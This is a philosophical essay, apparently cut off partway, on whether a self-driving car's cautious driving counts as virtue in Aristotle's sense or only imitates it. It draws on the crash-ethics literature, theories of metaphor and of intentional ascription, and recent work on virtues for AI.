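# Can an autonomous car have virtues and emotions, or only mimic them?

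## What a virtue is and what a self-driving car does

In an autonomous, or self-driving, car, software uses data from cameras and other sensors to control the steering, throttle and brakes. Suppose one of these cars is on a residential street and approaches a parked van tall enough to hide a child. No child is in view, the road ahead is clear and the speed limit allows the car to keep its speed, but it slows to a crawl to pass the van and then speeds up again. A passenger says that this was considerate.

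When people say the same of a human driver, they mean roughly that the driver had the possible child in mind and cared what happened to them. It is less clear what the passenger means about the car. The remark could be literally true, or it could be a convenient way of saying that the car did what a considerate driver would have done. The difference matters because a machine that can be considerate or reckless in the full sense starts to look like a moral agent, a being whose acts can be right or wrong and which others can perhaps hold responsible. If the car can only reproduce the conduct, praise and blame have to go elsewhere, most obviously to the people who built it and put it on the road.

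The example resembles a real case. On January 23, 2026, a driverless taxi run by Alphabet's Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026). The child had run out from behind a tall SUV and had minor injuries. Waymo said that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that its own model estimated a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Waymo's claim concerns the car's reactions, but according to HotHardware, in *Waymo Robotaxi Hits Child Near School, Triggering Federal Probe*, the federal investigators cared more about whether the car had exercised "appropriate caution" in a street full of children and double-parked cars, and whether 17 mph was a responsible speed to begin with. The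 word "caution" describes character, and here, as in the example of the parked van, it applies to how the car drove before there was anyone to react to.

### Aristotle's account of virtue

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle begins with a broad sense of "virtue." A thing's virtue, or excellence, is whatever puts it in good condition and makes it do its work well. The excellence of an eye makes it see well, and the excellence of a horse makes it good at running and at carrying its rider. A car with good brakes clearly has a virtue in this sense.

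Moral virtues, such as courage, temperance and justice, are a narrower category. Aristotle classes them as states of character rather than feelings or capacities for feeling, because we praise or blame people for how they are disposed towards anger and fear, not simply for feeling them or being able to. He defines moral virtue as "a state of character concerned with choice, lying in a mean", where the mean is fixed by the rational principle a person of practical wisdom would use. The mean is also relative to us. If ten pounds of food is too much for somebody and two pounds too little, a trainer will not automatically order six, which would be too little for Milo the wrestler and too much for a beginner. In the same way, the right speed past the van depends on the van, the street and whether school has just let out, so it can't be found by taking the midpoint between the speed limit and a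 standstill.

On this account, nobody has such a state by nature. People acquire it by habituation, repeatedly acting as the disposition requires, just as they become builders by building. Someone who keeps standing their ground in danger gets used to feeling confident instead of afraid, and becomes brave. Not everything can learn this way. A stone falls by nature, and throwing it upwards ten thousand times will not train it to rise.

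Modern accounts keep most of this and describe in more detail what a virtue includes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) treats a virtue as a deep-seated disposition to notice, value, feel, choose and act in characteristic ways. An honest person tells the truth, but she also chooses honest friends where she can and is not amused by tales of successful fraud. Because a virtue involves so much, it would be reckless, according to the entry, to credit someone with one after seeing a single action, or even a series of similar ones, without knowing their reasons. The passenger has the same limited evidence about the car, having seen it pass one van.

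Practical wisdom, *phronesis* in Greek, is the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and judge well what to do about it. In book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle stresses that it requires knowledge of particulars as well as general principles. In his example, someone who knows that light meats are healthy but not which meats are light will do less for anyone's health than someone who knows only that chicken is healthy. He adds that young people can be excellent mathematicians but not practically wise, because particulars become familiar only through experience. Similarly, a driver may sincerely believe in taking care around hidden hazards and still fail to see that this van, outside this school, is one.

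The part of the theory that bears most directly on machines is in book II, chapter 4, where Aristotle deals with a puzzle of his own making. He has said that people become just by doing just acts. But surely anyone who does just acts is just already? His answer starts from grammar. It is possible to produce a correct sentence by chance, or because somebody else supplied it, and neither makes one a grammarian. With virtue the gap is wider still, because a well-made product is good whatever went on in its maker, while a just act can come from someone who is not acting justly at all. To do it as the just person does it, the agent has to meet three conditions:

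1. The agent must know what they are doing.
2. The agent must choose the act, and choose it for its own sake.
3. The act must come from a firm and unchangeable character.

Three human drivers might slow down as the van does. One is looking for a house number, one is a learner whose instructor told him to slow down, and one thinks a child might run out. All three act in accordance with virtue, meaning that they do what a considerate person would do, whatever their reasons. Only the third is a candidate for being considerate, and even she has to pass the test of character, since she may not usually take such care.

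Aristotle thinks knowledge counts for little or nothing in possessing a virtue, while the other two conditions count for everything. That is awkward for anyone who hopes to build a virtuous car out of better sensors, because information about the street is what engineers can most readily supply. Firmness also looks attainable, at least on the surface, because software tends to do the same thing in the same conditions until someone updates it. The update is a problem if character must be "unchangeable", though the translation in Standard Ebooks' *Moral Virtue* has the milder "formed and stable". Choosing the act for its own sake is much harder to find in a machine, or even to look for. Feeling is a further condition, since Aristotle also takes the pleasure or pain that goes with an act as a sign of character, and philosophers disagree about whether virtue requires it.

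### From sensor data to the brakes

Whether a car could meet any of these conditions depends partly on what goes on inside it. The classical design is a chain of modules, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) lays out in this order:

1. Perception takes the sensor data, detects and classifies objects, works out where the car can drive, and estimates the position and velocity of everything moving nearby. At the van, its output is a stationary vehicle of a certain size by the kerb.
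2. Prediction forecasts where the other road users will go over the next several seconds. The van will stay where it is.
3. Planning produces a trajectory, meaning a path together with the speed at each point along it, that should be safe and comfortable.
4. Control turns the trajectory into commands to the steering, throttle and brakes.

The chain then runs again on fresh data, many times a second.

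This scheme does not easily handle a hidden child, because prediction works only on road users that perception has found. If the car slows, another part of the design must account for a person no sensor has picked up. Engineers can build this in several ways, and what the passenger's remark could mean depends on which one they choose.

The simplest method is a hand-written rule, such as "stay under 10 mph where a parked vehicle blocks the view of the kerb". A car with this rule slows for every parked vehicle that blocks the view, even on an empty industrial estate at three in the morning. It does not slow for a hedge unless someone included hedges in the rule. Such rules are easy to inspect, but, as *Algorithmic decision-making in AVs* (2019) points out in its review of the ethical proposals, they adapt less readily to new circumstances than a method that can adjust its estimates of how likely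 and how bad an outcome is.

That other method uses a cost function, a formula that gives each possible plan a number for how bad it is, so that the planner can pick the plan with the lowest. A toy version for the van would be

cost = seconds taken + (probability of a hidden child × harm if the car hits the child at that speed).

Suppose, using invented figures, that passing the van takes three seconds at 20 mph and six at 10 mph, and that an engineer has set the harm of hitting a child at 10,000 for the higher speed and 1,000 for the lower. For each speed, the car multiplies the harm by the chance of a child, adds the seconds, and chooses the speed with the lower total. If the chance is one in a thousand, the totals are 3 + 10 = 13 for keeping up speed and 6 + 1 = 7 for slowing, so the car slows. If the chance is one in ten thousand, the totals are 4 and 6.1, so the car keeps its speed.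 Whether the car behaves considerately therefore depends on one estimate and on weights that somebody chose.

The last option is to have the car learn a policy, which is a mapping from what the car senses to what it does. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes two main ways to learn the whole task, from sensor input to driving action. In imitation learning, engineers adjust a neural network until its outputs match what human drivers did in recorded situations. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions and a reward signal strengthens those that turn out well. One imitation system, CIL, maps a camera image, a few measurements and a high-level command directly to an action. Such designs are usually called "end-to-end", though the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) cautions that the term has become overloaded and that these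 systems keep internal structure. In all of them, training shapes the parts together around the final driving behaviour.

The explanation for the slowing therefore depends on how the car is programmed. With the rule, it is a line of code, and with the cost function, it is a handful of numbers. With an imitation policy, the car slows because the people in the recordings slowed for vans, and training has spread that pattern across a great many numerical settings that no one wrote by hand. Those people may well have slowed because they were thinking about children, but training requires the network only to match the slowing, not to have the thought.

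In book VI of the Nicomachean Ethics, Aristotle distinguishes practical wisdom from cleverness, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has set. Cleverness is admirable if the goal is noble and mere smartness if it is bad, but practical wisdom requires being good. A planner that minimises a cost function is clever in this sense, because it would minimise the function equally well if the harm term were set to zero. Aristotle also thinks people acquire virtues of character through habituation. A car that runs on a fixed rule is like his stone, which cannot be trained to rise however often it is thrown, because passing ten thousand parked vans doesn't change it. A learned policy does change through training, but imitation learning copies other people's acts, whereas Aristotle's learner becomes just by performing just acts himself. Reinforcement learning is closer to this because the system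 learns from its own actions, although being rewarded for slowing is hardly the same as slowing for its own sake.

### The "moral algorithm" and the crash debate

Most of the early writing on the ethics of self-driving cars was about moral algorithms rather than virtues. A moral algorithm is a software procedure that selects actions by criteria meant to be moral. This writing focused on the moment when a crash has become unavoidable but the car can still affect who gets hurt. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, argued that automated vehicles would almost certainly crash, that some of their decisions before a crash would have a moral component, and that there was no obvious way to encode complex human morals in software.

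The phrase "moral algorithms" is a little older than the 2016 debate that made it familiar. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) used it in *Autonomous Vehicles Need Experimental Ethics* for algorithms that would have to be consistent, avoid public outrage and not put off buyers. They took their cases from the trolley problem, the philosophers' puzzle about whether to sacrifice one person to save several. In one of their three online surveys, 310 people divided 100 points among cars that would always stay on course, always swerve, or choose at random. In another, three quarters of respondents thought a car should sacrifice its passenger to save ten pedestrians, but fewer than two thirds expected manufacturers to program it that way.

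The larger study, *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2016), appeared in the journal *Science* in June 2016. It found that people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers for the greater good, and wanted others to buy them, but preferred to ride in cars that protected the passenger at all costs. The same issue carried a commentary by the psychologist Joshua Greene. Daniel Callahan, a co-founder of the bioethics institute The Hastings Center, took the phrase "moral algorithm" from the two pieces for the subtitle of his essay *Driverless Cars*, which the center published. He quoted Greene's demand for theories precise enough to settle people's rights, "what virtue requires" and which tradeoffs are just, and replied that he did not think philosophers could provide them.

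Greene included virtue in the list, and also put "virtue acquisition" next to rules and utilitarian calculation in a set of undated slides on programming ethics. The idea got little further, partly because character had no ready translation into software. Gibea and Uszkai (2026) observe in *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* that the two best-known moral theories each have one. Utilitarianism, which judges acts by their total consequences, becomes a cost function, and deontology, which judges them by duties, becomes a set of constraints on what the car may do.

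The focus on crash dilemmas also left little room for virtue. In *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, a review of the debate, Nyholm (2018) notes that trolley cases reduce a situation to a few factors, set responsibility aside and assume that everyone knows how each option will turn out. That leaves only the chosen option to assess. A crash dilemma is a single occasion, while a disposition shows itself over many. Nyholm found it hard to come up with any virtue-ethical idea about how a car should crash, and suggested instead that designers might use the car to make its human users more careful. Callahan's essay also ends with human virtue, in this case the integrity of the companies and regulators involved.

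In *Virtue Ethics for Robots*, Hicks (2014) complained that robot ethicists looked for the right principle to apply to a single decision, whereas virtue ethicists look at an agent's character over time. His example was a child who runs out between parked cars, too late for the car to brake safely. The scene is nearly the same as the one with the van, but a few seconds later, when the considerate driver has already slowed down. Later writers have turned to the moments before such an emergency. Gibea and Uszkai use the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's list of "mundane" situations that deserve more study than trolley cases, such as approaching a crosswalk with limited visibility. They propose software with a working equivalent of practical wisdom to handle these situations.

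## Literal and metaphorical uses of virtue words

Suppose the passenger who found the car considerate goes on to call it prudent. Someone who hears "the car is prudent" could take it in at least four ways:

1. As a metaphor. The car is not really prudent, but comparing it to a prudent person helps the hearer see how it drives.
2. As a literal remark about a good artefact. Sharpness is the virtue of a knife, and getting past a van without hitting anyone is one of the virtues of a car.
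3. As a claim of functional virtue. The car has a disposition that guides its driving in the way prudence guides a person's, and the speaker leaves open whether it feels or understands anything.
4. As a claim of full moral virtue, with the knowledge, choice and settled character that Aristotle required.

The passenger uses the same words in each case and may not know which meaning she intends. One way to find out is to ask whether she expects the car to slow at other blind spots, such as a hedge beside a gate, whether she thinks it cares about the child who might be there, and whether she thinks it deserves praise.

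If the car has full moral virtue, the answer to all three questions is yes. A functional virtue supports only the prediction about the hedge, because a disposition that operates only beside vans does not do what prudence does in a person. The functional claim leaves open whether the car cares. An artefact's excellence does not support even the prediction about the hedge. A sharp knife will cut the next tomato, but its sharpness is no evidence that it can cut wire. Similarly, a car that excels at passing vans may have been built by engineers who never thought about hedges.

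Praise can grade something and can also give it credit. When people praise a knife for its sharp edge, they are only grading it, and the credit goes to its maker. When they praise a considerate driver, they are also giving her credit. People can grade a car highly as an artefact or for a functional virtue, but credit seems to require more than that.

### What a metaphor commits a speaker to

In *What Metaphors Mean*, the philosopher Donald Davidson (1978) argued that a metaphor has only the literal meaning of its words, so "prudent" means the same thing whether people say it of a driver or, metaphorically, of a car. Taken literally, a metaphor is usually false. A critic once called Tolstoy "a great moralizing infant" to make readers notice a likeness, though Tolstoy was an adult. On this view, a passenger who metaphorically calls a car prudent knowingly says something false to invite her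 hearer to compare the car with a careful person. She doesn't say how they are alike, and Davidson observes that everything is like everything else in endless ways. The metaphor therefore doesn't justify her hearer in expecting the car to slow down for hedges, as a careful person might.

Max Black, one of Davidson's main targets, thought metaphors had more content than this. In his example, "Man is a wolf", the speaker applies commonplaces about wolves to people, which emphasizes some features of people and plays down others. The commonplaces about prudent people include looking ahead, leaving room for error and saving for old age. Only the first two apply to a car. They imply something about how it drives, which a hearer could check the next time the car approaches a hedge. Davidson replied that if a metaphor had such a content, a clever enough person should be able to state it in plain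 words without losing anything.

Black (1979) answered that even if Davidson proved wrong, his criticisms should make people rethink how metaphor works. Elisabeth Camp finds that in later work Davidson appears to have given up his earlier view for one based on speaker's meaning, which is what a person means by her words rather than what the words mean. This later view seems to fit the passenger best, because her sentence can be false while what she means by it, perhaps that the car leaves itself room, is true.

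The dispute matters in practice when the speaker is a company. Davidson points out that the same sentence, with the same meaning, can be used as a metaphor or as a lie, so a man who says "Lattimore's a Communist" to deceive can always claim he was speaking metaphorically. A manufacturer that advertises a considerate car could make the same excuse after a collision.

Metaphors can also become literal through use. Davidson supposes that bottles did not always literally have mouths, though now they do. "Prudent" could likewise come to mean only "leaves wide margins" when people say it of cars. "The car is prudent" would then be literally true of many cars, but the passenger would still have no reason to think that any of them cared about a child. So whether a virtue word applies literally to a machine is a separate question from whether the machine has the virtue in the full sense.

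### Ascribing beliefs and goals to a machine

A claim of functional virtue is about what guides the car, so it has to be more than a comparison. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed a test for such claims. Ascribing a belief or an intention to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful when it helps someone understand the machine's structure, predict its behavior, or repair it.

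McCarthy wanted to ascribe mental qualities one at a time instead of bundling them into "a mind", and he declined to answer objections of the form "unless it also does X". He ascribed to a thermostat three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and the goal that the room should be OK, but no opinion about other things, such as who won the battle of Waterloo. When his own house was too hot upstairs, he wondered which thermostat mistakenly believed that something was too cold. In fact, a controller had "tried" to turn off the hot water and "couldn't" because a valve was stuck. An engineer might similarly ask whether a car that hit someone beside a van failed to register the van, thought a pedestrian unlikely, or tried to brake and failed.

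In a note, McCarthy wrote that it is hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to cars, although they are more complex than thermostats. He thought the same was perhaps true of a computer's hardware without its program, and the cars of 1979 had no program that planned their driving. For cars that have one, his criteria give different results depending on the design. He preferred the ascription with the fewest beliefs that still accounts for the behaviour. A car with a hand-written rule about parked vehicles needs only the belief that a parked vehicle is blocking the view. Someone who also ascribes the belief that a child may be hidden will expect the car to slow for hedges, which it doesn't. A planner that weighs time against harm stores a number for the chance of a hidden child, and the car's speed changes with that number, so the belief about the child helps explain what the car does.

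McCarthy also suggested defining a machine's output as deliberate if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. The comparison uses a simplified theory of the machine, in which one component can change while the others stay fixed. If an engineer sets the harm in the toy planner to zero and changes nothing else, slowing costs 6 and keeping speed costs 3, so the car no longer slows. By this definition, its original slowing was deliberate. The definition captures a real difference between the planner and a car that slows because of a sticking brake. But the "intention" here is a weight in a formula, and the fact that changing the weight changes the car's speed is poor evidence that the car cares about anyone.

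The philosopher Daniel Dennett took a similar approach in *Intentional Systems* (1971). An intentional system is one whose behaviour people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. *Dennett's Ark*, a review of a later book in the London Review of Books, describes the three "stances" he distinguished. People take the physical stance towards the weather when they predict it from the laws of physics, and the design stance towards a computer when they predict it from what its makers built it to do. They take the intentional stance when they treat something as a rational being with beliefs relevant to its goals. Someone who takes this stance towards the car assumes that it wants to avoid hitting people and that it believes they may step out from places it cannot see. She can then predict what it will do at a hedge, a bus stop or a skip without consulting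 the manual.

Her prediction may be wrong, and even if it is right, the talk of wants may add nothing. Jonathan Bennett addresses the second problem in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* with what he calls the unity condition. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many sensory inputs, and a physiologist is unlikely to find anything that all those episodes share and that is absent from behaviour unrelated to food. Saying that the animal is looking for food unites the episodes and allows predictions that nobody could otherwise make. A car that runs on the rule about parked vehicles fails this condition, because the rule already unites everything it does at blind spots. A learned policy might meet it if the policy slowed the car for vans, hedges, blind bends and crowded bus stops, and engineers found no simpler feature common to those scenes. The best description of what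 the scenes share might well be that somebody could be hidden there. Under this condition, "functional virtue" has a fairly demanding meaning, and whether a car has it can be tested.

People already talk about some other machines this way. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, an essay on large language models, argues that researchers who experiment on these models use intentional vocabulary everywhere and lack only a theory to justify it.

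John Searle, another philosopher, would have seen no justification in any amount of such talk. His car and his adding machine understand nothing, Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, wrote, because "they are not in that line of business". People say that an automatic door "knows when to open" because tools are extensions of their own purposes, and nothing follows about the door. Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, later gave the distinction a vocabulary. Intentionality is the property a mental state has of being about something, and he separated three kinds of sentence that seem to ascribe it:

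- "I am thirsty" ascribes intrinsic intentionality, because there really is a thirst in the speaker.
- "My lawn is thirsty" ascribes only as-if intentionality, which for Searle is not a kind of intentionality at all. The lawn merely behaves, or looks, as if it had some.
- A French sentence really does mean that someone is thirsty, but its meaning is derived from the people who use it.

By this scheme, the passenger's worry about the child is intrinsic, and the car's is as-if. The harm figure of 10,000 in the toy planner has derived intentionality. It stands for injury to a child because an engineer uses it that way, and the same number in another program could be the price of a boat.

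Searle argued that anyone who denies the difference between intrinsic and as-if intentionality will end up finding minds everywhere, since a falling stone behaves as if it wanted to reach the centre of the earth. McCarthy can reply that economy gives us no reason to assign beliefs to stones that neither change nor behave, and Bennett can reply that the law of gravity already provides whatever unity there is in falling. It is harder for them to answer Searle's example of a pharmacology journal article that calls the gut "a highly intelligent organ" and credits it with "decision making ability". The gut adjusts what it does to the quantity and composition of the food in it, so the description may even be useful. Searle asks whether anybody really believes there is no principled difference between this "gut brain" and the brain.

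Dennett (1993), in *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, called Searle's view of consciousness "highly idiosyncratic". Much of the analysis of the car holds whichever of them is right, however. Searle regards as-if descriptions as convenient and harmless provided nobody takes them literally, so he could accept every prediction about hedges that Dennett's method yields, but he would not infer from them that the car cares about the child. McCarthy's and Dennett's tools are good for finding out whether a car has a functional virtue, but they do little to answer the passenger's second question.

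### How the theory of virtue changes the answer

So far "full moral virtue" has meant Aristotle's version. In *Virtues for AI*, Jakob Ohlhorst (2025) criticizes the field for focusing too narrowly on that model. He defines a virtue broadly as an excellent disposition, and classifies virtues by domain, norm and mode.

A trait's domain is the area of life in which it is an excellence. Ohlhorst lists the moral, the epistemic (concerned with knowledge), the aesthetic and the practical. The practical domain covers fulfilling any goal or function well, and includes both a knife's sharpness and foresight. This makes "prudent" easier to apply to a car than "considerate", because a prudent driver may care only about his insurance premium, whereas consideration is for other people and so belongs to the moral domain.

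The norm is whatever makes the trait count as excellent. Ohlhorst distinguishes six, and each sets the car a different test:

| Norm | A trait is a virtue because | The car's slowing qualifies if |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue-first | it is one of the basic excellences people already recognise | it is what people already mean by prudence |
| Exemplarist | an admirable agent has it | a driver worth imitating has it |
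| Energetic | it is the excellent working of the agent's own capacities | it makes the best use of these sensors and brakes |
| Platonist | it serves a good outside the agent | it keeps people from harm |
| Eudaimonist | it helps its possessor flourish | it makes the car's own existence go well |
| Relational | it contributes to a community's harmony | it makes the street easier to share |

The Platonist test is the easiest for a car to pass, and the eudaimonist test is the hardest even to understand, because nobody knows what flourishing would be for a car. That matters because most human virtue ethics is eudaimonist. Love of All Wisdom's *why teach virtue to a robot* (2026) treats this as the key difference when it discusses Anthropic, an AI company that trains its chatbot Claude to act from dispositions instead of a simple set of rules. Ohlhorst thinks the energetic approach has the most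 potential for machines. One odd consequence of that approach is that a car could virtuously pass the van at a speed that would be reckless if the passenger were driving, because the car sees in every direction and brakes faster than any human.

Mode matters most for the passenger's question about caring. Virtues that philosophers call reliabilist are excellent because they dependably produce the right result, such as the car slowing when it should. Responsibilist virtues are excellent because good motivation governs them, so a responsibilist wants to know why the car slowed. The two kinds are not completely separate. Ohlhorst notes that the philosopher Linda Zagzebski doubts that a well-motivated disposition deserves to be called a virtue if it never succeeds.

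Julia Driver's theory is the clearest case of a reliabilist account in the moral domain. *Clockwork Courage* (Okamoto, 2023) quotes her definition of a moral virtue as "a character trait that would systematically produce actual good under normal circumstances". This definition doesn't mention motive. If the car's disposition to slow down prevents injuries systematically, the car meets every condition except, perhaps, having a character for the trait to belong to, and there is almost no difference between functional and full moral virtue. Her standard is demanding in another way, because it counts the effects on everyone. A car that crawled past every parked vehicle might look cautious to its passenger but fail the definition because it caused a steady number of rear-end collisions.

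Ernest Sosa's account of competence falls between the two modes. He defines a competence as a disposition to succeed when one tries, such as an archer's skill at hitting the target. Ohlhorst explains that the attempt must be accurate, meaning it achieves its aim; adroit, meaning it comes from the competence; and apt, meaning it succeeds because of the competence. The driver who slows beside the van to look for a house number gets past safely, but her slowing did not come from any competence in dealing with hidden hazards.

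If the car's aim was to avoid hitting a child and there was no child, it would have succeeded at any speed. Its safe passage was accurate, and the slowing may have been adroit, but the slowing does not explain why nobody got hurt. If its aim was to keep the risk low, the slowing fully explains the success, and the performance was apt. Most prudent acts are like this, in people too, because the danger they guard against is usually absent. An observer therefore has to judge prudence by the risks an agent takes, and the absence of accidents on one street is little evidence of those. Aptness also gives the car a modest claim to credit, because the success is due to something in the car. But the same is true of the cutler's knife, and Sosa's definition also requires trying, which somebody has to ascribe to the car before the account applies.

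Sosa adds auxiliary competences, which put an agent in a position to use its reliable ones well. Curiosity, for example, produces no true beliefs by itself, but it can get someone up a mountain from which they can see more. Ohlhorst treats auxiliary competences as a less demanding form of responsibilist virtue that machines could have, and gives the example of a plugin that made ChatGPT check its answers against Wikipedia. A car that moves towards the middle of the road to see further round a van does something similar.

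Ohlhorst credits Kari Coleman with the first explicit account of virtues for AI systems, published in 2001. Coleman catalogued virtues for "computational agents" and thought that most would be practical, serving the goals of users. Their moral aim would be human wellbeing, since she did not think the systems themselves could be subjects of moral value. Users' goals and human wellbeing can conflict beside the van, where the passenger wants to save three seconds but the wellbeing of a child, who is not a user, is at stake. A car that was good only at serving its passenger would have the practical virtue but lack the moral one.

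Ohlhorst doubted that any existing machine had responsibilist virtue. He wrote that machine-learning models did not reason, could not plan or investigate, and solved problems only by luck or because their training data strongly encoded the response. Those remarks are out of date, since current models plan long pieces of work, check their own steps and solve research problems whose answers nobody had written down. More machines now appear to meet his softer criterion, that an agent should be able to weigh reasons before deciding.

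Two of his points still hold. The first is that reliability is specific to a domain. His example is IBM's Watson, a system for diagnosing cancer, which might give arbitrary answers if someone showed it a photograph of the Teletubbies. Similarly, a car that is reliable around vans in one city may not be in another. The second is the distinction between modes. If a model reasons well about hidden children, we know it can reason about them, but a responsibilist still wants to know whether concern for them moves it. Following one complicated procedure also differs from taking a new consideration into account. If the passenger says that the school is having its sports day, a good driver will drive accordingly, but the toy planner can't unless an engineer has given it an input for that information.

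### Do the weaker readings change the subject?

A critic may accept all this and still object that people who ask whether a car can be virtuous mean the kind of virtue they admire in each other. Telling them that a car can be virtuous in the way a knife can be sharp does not answer their question. In Shimpei Okamoto's version of the objection, a hammer is never ethically excellent, however excellent it is as a hammer, and an excellent robot is likewise merely good at what it is for.

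He replies that a robot's purpose can include treating people well. Engineers put robots where their behaviour affects human wellbeing, so being an excellent robot can also mean being ethically desirable. He calls the resulting traits "virtual virtues". They serve the people around the robot, whereas a human virtue in the Aristotelian tradition serves its possessor's happiness. A robot soldier's courage may be "clockwork courage", but it is still useful to the robot's colleagues. This seems right about self-driving cars, at least, because nobody can say what makes a car good at driving itself down a residential street without mentioning the people on it.

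The critic can reply that a soldier may be an excellent sniper without being a virtuous soldier. Okamoto answers that virtual virtues are general and, like human virtues, must work well in every situation. Whether any machine meets that requirement is a separate question. A car that slows for vans but not for hedges does not, because its skill is narrow, like the sniper's.

Okamoto is less convincing on deception. The critic says that designers who make a machine look kind mislead people about what it is, and Okamoto replies that the appearance is sufficient for robots. It may be sufficient for someone who only needs the car to slow down, but not for a passenger who hears that the car is considerate and concludes that it cares about her. Only full virtue would support that conclusion, and her evidence supports a weaker claim.

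Other writers accept that machine virtues are a different subject from human ones. Ohlhorst separates "artificial" virtues from "anthropic" ones and says that machines need new virtues of their own because their structure is so unlike ours. *A for Artificial, but Also Alien* argues that the virtues of a far more advanced AI would be very strange to us because its body, needs and perception of time would be. Giving an old word a new use isn't dishonest if everyone knows about it. But "considerate" keeps its old associations, and a word such as "low-risk" would support the same predictions about hedges without suggesting that the car has feelings.

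The claim that the car is only a tool needs the same scrutiny. In the abstract of a paper on who is to blame for computer errors, Coleman argues that "computer as tool" is itself a metaphor, and one that makes it hard even to conceive of building a responsible computer. Calling the car a tool likens it to a hammer, but the likeness is limited because a car, unlike a hammer, can contain a setting for how much risk to a stranger is acceptable to save three seconds.

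## Whether a machine can act for reasons of its own

Rust can explain why a bridge collapsed, but it isn't the bridge's reason for collapsing. A driver has a reason in a stronger sense when she slows beside a van because she thinks a child might be behind it and takes that to count in favour of slowing. Engineers can explain why an autonomous car slowed by pointing to a rule, a weight or the driving it learned from, but this doesn't settle whether the car had a reason of its own. It seems to need one to meet Aristotle's requirement that a just person choose a just act for its own sake.

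Several philosophers in the Aristotelian tradition think a machine cannot act for reasons of its own, but they disagree about what it lacks. It could be consciousness, ends of its own, life, or freedom from its programming, and some of these would be harder for engineers to supply than others.

### Behaving virtuously without being virtuous

A robot can behave virtuously but cannot be virtuous, according to Constantinescu and Crisp (2022), in *Can Robotic AI Systems Be Virtuous and Why Does This Matter?* They write mainly about companion robots, but they count self-driving cars among the systems they mean. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

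1. A virtuous agent performs the right actions, with the right feelings and in the right way, and does so as part of a whole way of living.
2. Acting in the right way means acting for the right reasons and in the right circumstances.
3. Present and near-future AI can produce the right outward behaviour, but not from a firm character, for the right reasons, or with the practical wisdom that fits an act to its circumstances.
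4. So these systems can behave virtuously but cannot be virtuous.

They think the lack of feeling already disqualifies machines, but they set this requirement aside because opponents will call it too demanding and too human-centred. That leaves actions, reasons and circumstances. Gibea and Uszkai list only these three criteria when they apply the argument to autonomous cars, and their summary does not mention that the original list included feeling.

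Constantinescu and Crisp base their discussion of actions on Aristotle's distinction between doing what a virtuous person would do and doing it virtuously, for the right reasons and from a firm disposition. To decide whether a robot acts at all, they imagine a child in the path of a vehicle. A person who sees the danger might push the child clear, a stone rolling down a mountainside might do so by chance, or a robot might do it. They would accept that the robot acts more like the person than the stone if it has a general aim, such as protecting children's lives, and must reason about what that aim requires, instead of having only a rule about pushing children away from vehicles.

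They then concede that AI could arguably meet two of Aristotle's conditions already or soon, acting with knowledge and choosing the act for its own sake. But they argue that it cannot have a firm character, because character belongs to a life as a whole and nobody can assess it from isolated acts. This is surprising, since firmness looked easier for software to achieve than choosing an act for its own sake. "Firm" here has to mean more than repeatable. The trait must show throughout somebody's life, and driving is all a car does.

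The concession is also hard to reconcile with their next claim, that machines cannot act for the right reasons. A machine that chose to slow down for the sake of the child who might be there would surely already be acting for the right reasons.

Constantinescu and Crisp object to the way a machine arrives at its answer. A virtuous person has absorbed her reasons so thoroughly that she needn't check each time whether they are good ones. She also acts without inner struggle, unlike the merely self-controlled person, who does the right thing against his inclinations. A machine calculates what to do from its training data, and they hold that ethical deliberation is a different kind of thing from mathematical deliberation. They don't rely on the simpler argument that a machine only follows a list of rules and so cannot act for reasons at all. They point out that neural networks behave unpredictably,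 which might suggest that these machines do act for reasons, although this is weak evidence, since a roulette wheel is unpredictable too.

This seems to describe a learned driving policy the wrong way round. When it encounters the van, the policy turns camera images into a braking command without stopping to evaluate its reasons, and it has no contrary inclination to overcome. If effortlessness and harmony were the test, it would pass more easily than most drivers. Constantinescu and Crisp can answer this, because they specify in a note that they mean a difference in experience, not one between neurons and circuits. There is something it is like to be a good person, and they think there is nothing it is like to be the machine. But then their condition on reasons depends on consciousness, which brings back much of what they set aside along with feeling.

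Constantinescu and Crisp's condition on circumstances concerns practical wisdom, which they think requires a personal life history and an idea of how one should live. They add that neither textbooks nor examples of human responses contain a fixed body of ethical truths on which to train a machine, and that moral decisions, unlike chess games, are not won or lost. A machine could therefore have at most functional practical wisdom, which is competence without comprehension.

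The lack of an agreed body of ethical truths to teach a car is a weaker objection than the car's lack of a life history. Children are not given such a body of truths either, and some of them grow up wise by learning from disputed examples. A life history is harder to replace. A driver who once nearly hit a child remembers it differently from the way a car logs a near miss, because the event mattered to her.

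Constantinescu and Crisp limit their conclusion to the machines of 2022 and the near future. They do not rule out that machines might become virtuous in the distant future, perhaps if the machines came to weigh their own goals and happiness against those of others and set their own priorities. Such machines could also choose badly, and Constantinescu and Crisp end the paper by asking whether people are ready to live with vicious robots.

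### Judgement that no rule captures

Groff and Symons reach a similar conclusion in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?* without relying on consciousness. They divide Aristotle's "full" moral virtue into practical wisdom and good character, the latter meaning reliably having the right reactions and wanting to act well. For the sake of argument, they grant that a machine could have the outward equivalent of good character, although it has no feelings. Habits are regular, so a system might learn them from a large set of praiseworthy decisions, in the form "in circumstances x, the proper response is y, with some probability".

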